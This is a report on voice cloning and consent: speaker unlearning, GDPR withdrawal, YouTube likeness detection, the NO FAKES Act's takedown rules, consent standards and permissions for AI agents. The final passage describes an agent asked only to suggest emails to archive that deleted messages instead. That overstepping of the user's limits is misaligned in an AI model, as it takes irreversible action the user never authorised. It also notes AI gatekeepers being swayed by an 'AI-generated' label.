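| 15 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

The altered models lose most of their advantage at 100 voices, while a filter with perfect information about who is speaking works equally well for any number of voices. The automatic filter recognised speakers by comparing embeddings, using a standard threshold, and it replaced other people's voices about as thoroughly as the protected ones. For a hosted service, identifying the speaker is therefore harder than replacing the voice. Someone who runs an open-weight model can skip the filter, which is the main reason to alter the model itself.

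Lertpetchpun and colleagues also found voices from the training data slightly harder to suppress than unfamiliar ones, so training does leave some trace of a person. They tested one model with one automatic judge and no human listeners. Outside voice cloning, *ROVER* describes similar problems: when a generative model must forget several identities, the deletions interfere with one another, and attackers can undo them.

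According to *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026), existing methods deliberately make speech recognition inaccurate for people who ask to be forgotten, and nobody has yet removed a speaker's traces while still transcribing that speaker well. Ferrer might reasonably want a company to forget her voice and still have her phone take dictation accurately.

### What European data protection law adds

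The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent at any time. Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and companies must tell people about their right to withdraw before they consent. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

The right to withdraw consent applies only where a company relies on consent rather than another legal ground. Under its privacy policy, ElevenLabs relies on contract to make a clone and on consent to offer it to others in the Voice Library. To train its models, it relies on its "legitimate interest", or on consent where the law requires it. If Ferrer lives in Spain, she can withdraw from the library, but to stop the training she would normally have to object or opt out.

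The notice period is hard to reconcile with this. ElevenLabs says it applies a withdrawal "going forward", yet customers can generate new speech with the voice for another 30 days or more. Ferrer has a stronger argument than the company, which could say that the owner accepted this delay when she shared her voice. A right to withdraw at any time means little if it takes effect months later, and the Addendum states that it does not limit anyone's data protection rights. The company could easily defend taking a few days to switch off its systems, but not 180 days.

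Whether withdrawing consent affects a trained model depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out a test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model counts as anonymous only if anyone using means they could reasonably be expected to try is very unlikely to extract personal data about the people whose data it was trained on, or to obtain such data through queries. National authorities decide case by case whether a model meets this test.

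The board then considered models that a company had trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, authorities judge the effect on later use case by case. If another company runs it, that company should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or authority had found a violation. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation does not affect that use.

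These scenarios concern training that was unlawful from the start, whereas Ferrer's consent was valid when the company used it. The test for anonymity still matters to her. A clone made to reproduce her voice would almost certainly fail it. The result for a general model is less clear, because even a model that holds nothing about her can copy her voice from a recording of her supplied by a stranger. Such a model might pass the test and still be just as useful to an impostor.

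France's data protection authority, CNIL, has since given more practical advice. It says the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise it, and suggests filters around the model as one way to prevent this. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a developer can deal with many requests at once by retraining periodically. It should give its customers the updated model, and may require them by contract to use it. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the developer should filter the output, preferably with general rules instead of a list of people who objected.

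That preference makes sense for a chatbot that might reveal a home address, but it works badly for voice cloning, because a general rule against reproducing real people would also ban licensed clones. To block the voices of people who have withdrawn consent, a cloning service has to keep something that identifies them. It could keep only an embedding, use it only for blocking, and tell them so.

CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* also accepts that some withdrawals will have limited effect. A developer need not keep identifying details just so that people can withdraw later, provided it told them about the limits beforehand, for instance that it could not erase their data from the model. People can then make an informed choice, but because that choice is close to permanent, the warning deserves at least as much prominence as the fee.

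### Who should keep the finished work?

Ferrer's publisher has good reasons to keep selling an audiobook after she withdraws consent. It has paid for the narration and editing, and listeners may be halfway through a series. If she could recall every chapter, publishers would pay her less or demand a buyout. Human narrators cannot usually recall a recording they have come to dislike, and the video game actors' agreement lets performers suspend consent only for new material.

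But a human narrator has read every sentence, while Ferrer may not hear what her clone has said until the book is on sale. The less she knew about a recording beforehand, the stronger her claim to stop it. Her claim is stronger still when people take the recording as her current view, as they do with an advertisement. Someone who hears her recommend a car in 2031 will assume she still recommends it.

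A contract could reflect these differences by letting the publisher keep selling titles Ferrer approved and finish any book already in production, but not begin new ones, after she withdraws consent. Without the right to finish, a withdrawal after chapter 12 of 20 would leave the publisher with a novel it could not sell. A royalty on later sales would also help, because Ferrer is paid per finished hour and would otherwise earn nothing more from a book that sells for another decade.

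A notice period should not protect recordings that broke the licence, since Ferrer never agreed to them. If her clone reads a car commercial for the publisher, she should be able to demand its removal the same day. A Voice Library customer who makes the same commercial has followed the rules, so Ferrer has no such claim under the Addendum. The marketplace could fix this by giving advertisements an expiry date, after which the customer would have to ask her permission again.

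## Detection, takedown and law when permission is ignored

Ferrer can object to an unauthorised car commercial only if she knows it exists. Lehrman and Sage discovered their clones by chance on a podcast. Finding copies systematically requires software that compares new media with a stored reference for a person's face or voice, and YouTube has built such a system for its own site.

### How YouTube looks for a copied face

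YouTube's likeness detection works much like Content ID, its older system for finding copyrighted material, but it searches for people. The guide that YouTube publishes for creators describes this process:

1. A channel owner or manager aged over 18 agrees to biometric matching and submits a government ID and a short selfie video. Verification can take up to five days.
2. YouTube builds a template of the person's face from the selfie video and from images in the person's own uploads.
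3. Software searches each newly uploaded video once for the faces of everyone who has enrolled.
4. Possible matches appear in a list, which the person can filter by number of views or by the size of the channel.
5. For each match, the person can ask for removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request, or archive the match and leave the video online.
6. YouTube staff assess the privacy requests and email the outcome.

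The software searches each video only when it is uploaded, so a fake posted before Ferrer enrolled would probably never appear on her list. She could still report it manually.

YouTube began developing its deepfake detection tool in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). It first offered the tool only to channels in its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with creators, then added politicians, journalists and the clients of talent agencies. By mid-2026 it had opened enrolment to all eligible creators aged 18 or over, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*, though some countries remained excluded.

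Face matching doesn't help a narrator much, since an advertiser can play her cloned voice over footage of a car. YouTube announced a voice component in September 2026. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) described it as an extra layer to make matches more accurate, while *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) said voice would come later. In November, *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) still defined the tool as face matching. On 4 December, YouTube said it now detects AI-simulated singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). It also cut payouts for AI-generated music (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). Singers gain most from this, while Ferrer's case, ordinary speech with no face on screen, remains the hardest.

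YouTube has described the results only in general terms. Amjad Hanif, its vice president of creator products, said that people may see many matches but rarely ask for removal, because most videos turn out to be "fairly benign or additive", according to TechYes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, a copy of a report by The Verge. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* applies the phrase "very small" to actual removals, whereas Hanif was talking about requests. Neither article gives a number. A low number of requests is good news if Hanif's explanation is right, but it doesn't show how many harmful videos the software missed, and YouTube warns in its guide that it does miss some.

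Searching at this scale also produces false matches. If the software compares one enrolled face with those in 10 million new videos and wrongly matches one video in a million, the person has ten strangers' videos to look through. A looser threshold would find more fakes but also produce more false matches. Voice companies face the same trade-off at enrolment.

### What a match cannot tell

A match shows only that a face in a video resembles an enrolled face, so the video may be genuine. YouTube warns creators that their lists of matches may include ordinary clips of themselves, which they cannot remove on privacy grounds. If Ferrer had appeared on camera in a podcast interview, the interview could be listed with the fakes.

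The guide also describes no step that checks a match against a contract or a registry. If Ferrer had licensed her face to a Spanish bookshop, the software would match the bookshop's advertisement as well as an impostor's, and she would have to recognise the licensed video herself. That is easy for someone with two clients, but an actor whose agency has sold hundreds of permissions would need a list of them and a way to link each video to its licence.

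In deciding on a request, YouTube's staff consider whether the video is realistic, whether the uploader labelled it as AI-generated and whether viewers can identify the person, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*. They also judge whether the video is parody or satire, for which they make exceptions. The labelling criterion is odd from Ferrer's point of view, because a label would tell viewers that she hadn't spoken the words but wouldn't change the fact that she hadn't given permission.

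Since August 2026, a likeness claim on YouTube has been able to block a video. Uploaders can dispute the claim under four categories (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). A blocked video doesn't count as a strike against the channel. YouTube doesn't offer the person a share of the video's revenue, so someone who would have licensed a popular fan video can block it but not be paid for it.

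To find Ferrer, the software has to scan every face in a new video, including children's, though YouTube says it immediately discards the data on people who haven't enrolled. YouTube may keep an enrolled person's template and legal name for up to three years after their last sign-in, unless they withdraw. It needs separate permission to train its detection models on the template, which the person can refuse or later revoke.

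Companies such as Loti and Vermillio sell monitoring across many sites to performers and their agencies, and can ask platforms to take copies down. This service suits an actor whose face advertisers want to steal, but is harder to justify for a narrator who may never have been cloned. Monitoring companies also cannot hear fraudulent phone calls or read private messages.

### Removal duties and state laws already in force

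Detection is of little use unless somebody has to act on it. The strongest federal duty to act in the United States covers only intimate images. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the law makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires social media sites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Platforms had a year to set up their removal procedures. A victim needs no registry entry or proof of commercial value, but the law would not help Ferrer with a car commercial.

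State laws fill some of the gap. Lathrop GPM, a US law firm, and Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026) describe several:

| Law | What it does | Use to someone like Ferrer |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 927 | Makes some contract clauses unenforceable if they let a replica replace a performer's work without a reasonably specific description of the uses and without a lawyer or union on her side | Protects her from a vague clause |
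| California AB 1836 | Creates liability for unauthorised replicas of dead personalities | Protects her heirs, if she is well enough known |
| New York's post-mortem right | Now covers digital replicas | Much the same |
| New York's synthetic performer law, in force since 9 June 2026 | Requires a conspicuous notice in advertisements that feature an AI-generated performer | Little |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | Protects anyone's voice from unauthorised AI copying | Direct, if Tennessee law applies |

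New York's disclosure law covers any advertisement that New York consumers see, wherever the advertiser is based. It helps human actors by showing when invented performers replace them. But it defines a synthetic performer as one whom viewers would not recognise as any real person, and it exempts audio advertisements, so it would not require an advertiser who copied Ferrer's voice for a radio spot to disclose the copying.

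Some celebrities have also turned to trademark law. Fenwick reports that Matthew McConaughey registered elements of his voice and likeness as federal trademarks and that Taylor Swift has made similar filings. Trademark law mainly prevents confusion about who makes or endorses a product, so it is better suited to advertisements than to fake audiobooks. Registering a voice also makes little sense for a narrator whose listeners may not know her name.

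### The NO FAKES Act

A US federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone the same right in every state. A discussion draft came out in 2023, and the version introduced on 20 May 2026 was the bill's fourth appearance, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that some senators still wanted changes to avoid chilling speech.

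On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he worried about satire and about the AI images President Trump shares. Senator Chris Coons, a co-sponsor, called the bill the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The House version was still in committee in August, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. The United States therefore still has no general federal right in a person's voice or face.

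The committee's text, which the U.S. Congress published on 24 June, would let people license their digital replicas but not sell the underlying right during their lifetime. Creditors could not seize that right. A licence would need a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and could last no more than ten years. A child's licence would need court approval, last no more than five years and end when the child turned 18. Licences under a union agreement that deals with replicas would be exempt from these rules.

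Ferrer's one-year contract would be well within the bill's ten-year limit. A buyout "forever", like the one Equity warned its members about, would be cut to ten years if US law governed it and the parties signed after the bill became law. The bill would also settle the dispute over finished work in the publisher's favour, because a recording made under a valid licence could stay in use on that licence's terms after the licence ended.

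The bill would prohibit using an unauthorised replica in public, but it does not regulate training, and somebody who cloned Ferrer's voice and kept the result private would not violate it. A company could be liable for a tool only if the tool was designed mainly to copy specific people without permission, had little other commercial purpose, or was marketed that way. A general cloning service could ask users to tick a box confirming they have permission, as several did when Consumer Reports tested them, and still comply.

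An injured person could claim the larger of two amounts: the actual harm plus the copier's profits, or a fixed sum.

| Who made the replica available | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that made a good faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |

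If a car manufacturer used Ferrer's clone in three commercials, she could claim at least $75,000, far more than most narrators could prove they had lost. Without a fixed sum, a lawsuit would usually cost more than she could win. The limit in the last row applies after 150 copies, so a large platform would have good reason to set up a takedown process.

### How a takedown would work

For a site that hosts users' videos, the U.S. Congress text sets out a sequence like the one in US copyright law:

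1. Ferrer sends the site's registered agent a signed notice. It names her, gives enough information to find the video, and states her good faith belief that nobody authorised the replica and that none of the bill's exceptions applies.
2. The site removes the video as soon as is practical and tells both her and the uploader.
3. The site also removes later uploads whose digital fingerprint matches the video.
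4. The uploader may send a counter-notice explaining why the removal was a mistake.
5. If the site chooses to restore the video, it waits at least 14 days, and it cannot restore it if Ferrer has sued in the meantime.

Ferrer could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the site to identify the uploader. Anyone who sent a false notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as knowingly making a false claim.

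The fingerprint rule would spare Ferrer from reporting the same commercial repeatedly, but it would not catch a new commercial in the same voice. The bill expressly exempts sites from any general duty to look for replicas, so she or a monitoring service would still have to find each new one.

### Could a registry entry count as notice?

Venable's lawyers wrote in June 2026 that the Human Consent Registry gives people no separate right to sue and that it was not yet clear whether ignoring it would have any legal consequence. No court is known to have ruled against a company for ignoring an entry since then, and the registry has existed for less than six months.

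If the NO FAKES Act passed, Venable suggests, a company's failure to query the registry, or to honour what it found there, could be evidence of knowing disregard for people's rights. The committee's text supports half of this. What an entry would be worth depends on who ignored it:

| Who ignored Ferrer's entry | What liability would require | What the entry would add |
|---|---|---|
| A video site that hosted the commercial | A notice that identifies the commercial, or deliberate avoidance of one | Almost nothing, since an entry identifies a person but no video |
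| The car manufacturer | Knowledge that the replica was unauthorised, or deliberate avoidance of that knowledge | Good evidence, if the manufacturer had looked her up |
| A general cloning service | A tool built or marketed to copy specific people without permission | Little |
| A stranger who cloned her at home and posted the result | The same knowledge as the manufacturer | Little, since the stranger already knows nobody asked her |

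The manufacturer's row matters because, under another rule, a company that is not an online service would escape liability if it removed the commercial promptly once it learned the truth. Suppose the manufacturer bought the narration from an agency that claimed to have permission. Without other evidence, it could say that it learned of the problem only from Ferrer's complaint. That would be hard to believe if a log showed that its staff had read her entry a month before the broadcast. Even though her answer was "allowed with terms", the company would know that it had never agreed any terms with her.

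A company that never checked the registry is in a better legal position, because US courts do not usually treat carelessness as deliberate avoidance. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that deliberate avoidance requires both a belief that the fact is very probably true and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manufacturer that had never heard of the registry would not meet that standard. The law could therefore reward companies for not checking, unless regulators or customers came to expect the check as ordinary care. The bill protects platforms from a similar risk by providing that their voluntary use of removal tools does not by itself prove knowledge of a particular violation.

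A registry entry would not be a safe basis for using someone's voice or likeness. An "allowed" entry that covers every use probably lacks the reasonably specific description that a licence would need. A refusal adds little, because the bill is opt-in and already requires permission.

The bill would create a public directory of rights in dead people's likenesses, run by the US Copyright Office. Heirs would have to register to keep the right for more than ten years after a death, and it would end 70 years after the death at the latest. Thomas Edison's heirs would have no right, while Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate could hold one until 2038 if it registered and showed recent authorised use. The directory would list who can give permission but not what they permit, and the bill doesn't provide one for living people.

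A registry can still help under existing law. California's publicity statute covers people who knowingly use someone's voice or likeness, so a record that the defendant had seen a refusal would be useful evidence. European copyright law gives a refusal direct legal effect. The EU's 2019 copyright directive includes an exception that permits text and data mining, but the exception does not apply to works whose rights holders have reserved that right in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for online content. This rule protects works, so it covers Ferrer's recordings, if she holds the rights to them, but not the sound of her voice.

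### Why a label is not a permission

The EU's main rule on AI-generated media, Article 50 of the AI Act, requires disclosure. Companies that provide generators of synthetic sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and those who use an AI system professionally must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of people, places or events. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements, and in November 2025 the European Commission began work on a voluntary code of practice for marking and labelling.

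A manufacturer that cloned Ferrer's voice could comply with all of this by announcing that an AI had voiced the commercial, without getting her permission or paying her. To object in Europe, she would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR or national personality rights.

An AI label can weaken the position of the person being imitated. AI gatekeepers in Ren's experiment approved some requests because a record described the portrait as AI-generated, and YouTube considers labels when it decides whether to remove a video. Under the U.S. Congress text, however, disclosing the use of AI is no defence. That is the better rule for licensing, because a label protects the audience from deception, but a labelled commercial in a stolen voice still takes work from the voice's owner.

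In 2025 the Danish government proposed an amendment to the copyright act that would let anyone, famous or not, demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face or voice made without their consent. The amendment had exceptions for parody and satire and a planned start date of 31 March 2026. Britain has no general right of personality, so performers there have had to rely on contract, data protection and passing off, a claim that a trader misled customers into believing the performer had endorsed something. Equity has campaigned for a personality right, and a government consultation that opened in December 2024 asked whether the law on digital replicas was adequate.

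### Satire, news and history

US civil liberties groups oppose the NO FAKES Act because a right to stop replicas would also let people stop some speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) signed a letter against the bill with nine other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the R Street Institute. They prefer narrow laws aimed at specific harms. FIRE, which campaigns for free speech, argues that the bill turns a narrow protection into a broad property right, and that fraud and defamation are already unlawful when committed with AI.

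In Senate testimony on an earlier draft, Ramsey (2024) asked for specific exceptions to liability, and the 2026 text includes several. It permits replicas in genuine news, public affairs or sports coverage where the replica is relevant to the story; in documentaries and biographical works; in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; and in fleeting uses. Advertisements for such works may also include these replicas. A news programme could therefore play the fake car commercial in a report about voice theft. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

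Critics object that the list is closed. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that lawful speech outside it loses protection, and that platforms will remove even listed speech to be safe. *R Street Institute's Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act*, which addresses an earlier version of the bill, argues that the right regulates speech by its content. US courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The coalition thinks the bill would fail this test because it assumes that every replica needs permission and leaves speakers to work out whether an uncertain exception covers them.

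The bill's exceptions are unclear in borderline cases. Satire qualifies if it is "consistent with the public interest", and a comedian can't know in advance how a judge will read that. A biographical replica is not exempt if it gives the false impression of being an authentic recording in which the person took part. Some viewers would have seen the Sora videos of King stealing from a shop as crude satire, and others as realistic clips of a man who could no longer respond. It is unclear whether the bill would exempt them. Still, judges have faced the same problem for decades when weighing the right of publicity against free speech, and a law that listed no exceptions would be worse.

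The more practical danger is mistaken removal. In *Tell Congress*, written for EFF, Trendacosta (2026) calls the bill another layer of censorship on top of existing takedown systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) objected that people sending notices had to consider only whether a video was a replica, although satire can be a replica too. The 2026 text meets that objection by requiring senders to state also that no exception applies, and to pay if they never considered whether one did.

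Sites would still have more reason to remove videos than to keep them. Under the bill, a site could owe damages for leaving an unlawful replica online, but would owe a comedian nothing for taking down a lawful parody. A site with an objectively reasonable belief that a video was not an unauthorised replica would owe only actual damages, which reduces the incentive to remove videos but does not eliminate it. Fingerprint matching adds a further risk, because software may match a banned clip without detecting that a journalist is quoting it.

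EFF also argues that people could license away control of their likeness to a studio or label, and that the bill's limits on such deals are too weak, according to Complete Music Update (2026). The bill lets a record company with an exclusive contract send takedown notices and sue over a replica of its artist. This helps singers who have no time to police the internet, but the label's interests may differ from the singer's.

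The counter-notice is the least defensible part. Ferrer could sign her complaint electronically in a minute. To answer it, the uploader would have to sign on paper before a notary, give an address and telephone number that the site must pass on to her, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Even then the site need not restore the video, and if it does, it must wait two weeks. If a site removed a joke about a politician in the last week of a campaign, the joke could not return until after the election, so the removal would in effect be permanent. Uploaders who expect to be sued have reason to identify themselves, but an electronic signature under penalty of perjury would identify them just as well, and Ferrer would lose nothing.

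## Extending the model to personal data and AI agents

A takedown starts when Lucía Ferrer recognises her own voice in a commercial, but she could not recognise most of the other data AI companies may hold about her, such as a scan, a message to a friend or a guess about her health. Several groups still want to govern this data the way a licence governs a voice, with detailed permissions that software can check. Others want the same kind of permissions for AI agents, which are programs that act for a user by reading files, sending messages or spending money.

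### How far other data resembles a voice

Ferrer's voice is fairly easy to license because it has one bearer, separable uses and an established price. Listeners can also recognise it in the output, so she or someone else may hear a public breach. The table compares other personal data with her voice on these five points.

| | Her voice | Her medical record | Her messages | Traits that software infers |
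|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person concerned | Yes, apart from sound-alikes | Mostly, but genetic results also describe relatives | No, at least two | Yes, but the model learned from other people |
| Recognisable output | Yes | Rarely | Only if somebody quotes them | No |
| Separable uses | Yes | Yes, on the whole | Partly | Hardly |
| A price | Per hour | For large collections | None in ordinary use | Advertisers pay, but not her |
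| Detectable breach | If it is public | Seldom | Seldom | Almost never |

**Medical records** are the most like a voice in having separable uses, because treatment, billing, research and insurance are different activities. Ferrer could sensibly let her doctors read a scan and let a university train a tumour detector on it, but keep it from insurers. She would struggle to notice a breach, though, because if a company trained a rival detector on her scan without permission, nothing in its diagnoses of other patients would point back to her. Her scan would also be hard to price, because one scan among a million adds almost nothing to the model even when the whole collection is worth a lot.

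Genetic results fit the model even less well. If Ferrer inherited a harmful gene variant from one parent, each of her full siblings has a 50% chance of carrying it. A sister who has chosen not to learn her own risk has an interest in who sees Ferrer's result. But if every relative had to agree, one cousin could block Ferrer's treatment. A reasonable rule would let her use the result for her own care without asking anybody, but require more than her signature before a company adds it to a searchable database.

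**Private messages** always involve someone else. Suppose Ferrer asks an AI assistant to summarise a conversation about a friend's divorce. The friend expected Ferrer to read those messages, but never agreed to let an AI company store them. Ferrer could ask one friend for permission, but asking everyone in a group chat of 40 would be impractical. The likeness pattern can still limit what happens afterwards. Ferrer could allow the summary but forbid storage and training, which would protect her friend as well.

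Assistants that serve several people at once, in a hospital or a household, make this harder because everyone writes to the same memory. *GateMem* (Zhe Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such assistants answer legitimate questions, withhold what a particular person may not see, and forget information on request. An assistant needs all three abilities, because one that refused every question would protect private information but be useless.

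**Inferred traits** are the worst fit. In a 2013 study, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers to predict personal traits. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly distinguished them 88% of the time. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but anyone with a similar model can make the same guess about people who never did. Refusing to supply training data therefore does not protect Ferrer, just as deleting her recordings does not stop a speech model from cloning her. She also cannot forbid a guess she does not know about, and a wrong guess might lose her a job as easily as a right one.

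### Schemes that record detailed consent

Organisations that handle personal data have worked on detailed consent for years, mostly separately from the people designing likeness registries. ISO/IEC TS 27560, a 2023 technical specification, gives companies a common format for recording consent: whose data it concerns, who may process it, for which purpose, and when the person gave or withdrew permission. The person can keep a matching receipt. An auditor could use these records to check a company's claims, but the format doesn't stop a company from processing data without a record. Companies keep the records in-house, so outsiders cannot easily count how many companies use the format.

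HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health records, has a more expressive format. A consent record in its FHIR standard contains a rule that permits or denies, and can name the people, actions, purposes, kinds of data and dates it covers. The rule can contain exceptions, so Ferrer could let her hospital share everything with her family doctor except her psychiatric notes. But a doctor who sees a prescription for lithium can guess roughly what the missing notes contain. The hospital could hide the prescription too, but then somebody might prescribe a drug that interacts with lithium. In the 2023 release of FHIR, HL7 still labelled this consent format "trial use".

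India has probably gone furthest in practice. Since 2021, people there have been able to send their bank data to a lender through an "account aggregator", a company that the central bank licenses. Each request specifies the kinds of account, the purpose, the dates the data covers, how often the lender may fetch it and how long the lender may keep it. The customer approves or rejects the request in an app and can later withdraw consent. The aggregator passes on encrypted data that it cannot read. In 2025 India's finance ministry counted more than 100 million users who had linked an account.

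Much of that success comes from a regulator that imposed one format and from the prospect of a loan, which gives people a reason to use the system. The loan also makes the choice less free, because someone who needs it, like a performer who needs a job, cannot easily refuse.

India is now extending the idea beyond finance. Rules published in November 2025 provide for registered consent managers, services through which people can give, review and withdraw permissions in one place. A consent manager must keep records for at least seven years, must not be able to read the data it passes on, and must act in the person's interest as a fiduciary. Under the rules, registration begins in November 2026 and most companies' duties take effect in May 2027, so there is no real adoption to measure yet.

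IEEE 7012, nicknamed MyTerms, reverses the usual order. According to IEEE (2026), the engineering association that published the standard on 20 January 2026, the person offers terms to the company:

1. The person picks one or more standard agreements from a list that a neutral, non-business body maintains, much as an artist picks a Creative Commons licence.
2. Her software points the website, app or AI agent to those agreements.
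3. The company accepts one of them or none. The standard does not cover haggling.
4. If the company accepts, both sides sign electronically.
5. Each side keeps a matching record that it can retrieve in a dispute.

Like the Human Consent Standard, MyTerms uses the person's own terms, but it ends in an agreement that the company has signed, so the company cannot claim it never saw them. However, the terms have no effect unless the company signs, and a company that profits from tracking people has little reason to. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* plans pilots, training and certification to bring MyTerms into use, but gives no adoption figures.

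### Consent fatigue and the cookie banner

For years, European websites have often asked visitors for permission through cookie banners. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined popular British websites that used the five leading cookie banner tools and found that only 11.8% of the banners met the minimum requirements the researchers derived from European law. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but differences this large suggest that a click on "accept" reflects the banner's layout as much as the visitor's wishes.

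More detail means more questions. If Ferrer visited 20 new sites a week and each asked her about three purposes, she would face 3,120 decisions a year. At ten seconds each, that is almost nine hours of clicking, and she would still know little about what each company does. Blocking ads, by contrast, takes one action that works everywhere, and *Hey Europe* (Searls, 2026) cites an estimate that 1.77 billion people do it. Searls chaired the MyTerms working group, so he has a stake in the argument, but the figure suggests that people will protect themselves when one action is enough.

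Global Privacy Control applies that idea to the sale of data. Someone switches it on once in a browser or an extension, and the browser then sends `Sec-GPC: 1` with every page request. Most websites ignored a nearly identical earlier signal, Do Not Track, because no law required them to respond. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the newer signal as a request to stop selling or sharing that person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal. From January 2027, another California law requires browsers to offer such a setting.

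Comparing the two signals gives the best evidence of what would make a consent registry work. Their code is nearly identical, so the legal duty must explain much of the difference in how companies respond. But Global Privacy Control works partly because it is crude. It carries a single refusal, of the sale or sharing of data, which may not cover a company that trains its own AI on its own customers' data.

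In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a more ambitious rule. Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to data law, would have required websites to accept people's automated privacy choices. Searls reports that the presidency of the Council, which represents national governments, removed the article in June 2026, citing concerns about evidence and technical challenges. The privacy group noyb blamed lobbying by Google. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked in September for the article to be restored, with signals that would bind each company for each purpose.

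National governments did not restore it in the position they agreed on 21 October, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Under that position, a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). A site could still ask the same visitor about three times a year. The Council also wants the GDPR to state expressly that developers may rely on "legitimate interest" to process personal data for AI without consent. Many developers already do so, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawyers have disputed whether they may. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

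### How a user gives an AI agent permission

An AI agent needs access to a user's accounts, and giving it her password would let it do anything she can. Most services use a protocol called OAuth to avoid this. Suppose Ferrer wants an agent to collect her publisher's payment statements. She signs in to her email provider, which asks whether the agent may read her messages. If she agrees, the provider gives the agent a token, a digital credential that the agent presents with each request. Simplified, the token might hold this:

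```json
{
  "user": "Lucía Ferrer",
  "agent": "bookkeeping assistant",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "resource": "messages from her publisher",
  "expires": "2027-03-31"
}
```

The provider's server compares each request with the token. It would refuse a request to send a message, to open a letter from Ferrer's doctor or to do anything in April. Ferrer can also cancel the token early. Like a likeness licence, the token has a scope and an end date. The email provider can enforce these terms itself because it holds the messages, but nobody holds Ferrer's voice in that way.

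OAuth's designers assumed that a person would be present and that one program would receive the permission. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how agents break both assumptions, since an agent may work while the user is away and pass part of the job to another agent. An "on-behalf-of" token names the user and the agent separately, so a server can see who is acting for whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the user also sign a delegation token, with an expiry date or an address where others can check whether the user has cancelled it.

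When an agent hands work to another agent, it should pass on no more permissions than it has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems that enforce this cryptographically, so that an agent with permission only to read cannot give another agent permission to send. In one design it describes, a shared agent keeps working after a permission is cancelled, as long as another independent permission still covers it. Another design tracks what an agent has already done, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that reads Ferrer's bank statements and then sends email could leak her finances.

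*Delegation Rights* (2026) asks for permission that is explicit, specific to a task and revocable, and for logs of what the agent did and under which authority. Revoking permission should also stop queued work without closing the user's account. The same rule would help voice owners in a marketplace, some of whom now wait out a notice period while customers keep generating speech.

### Do agents stay within what users allowed?

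A token limits what an agent can do, but users usually allow less than the token does. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list and also deletes some of the messages. It had the technical access to delete them, and they were just promotions, but Emily had asked only for suggestions.

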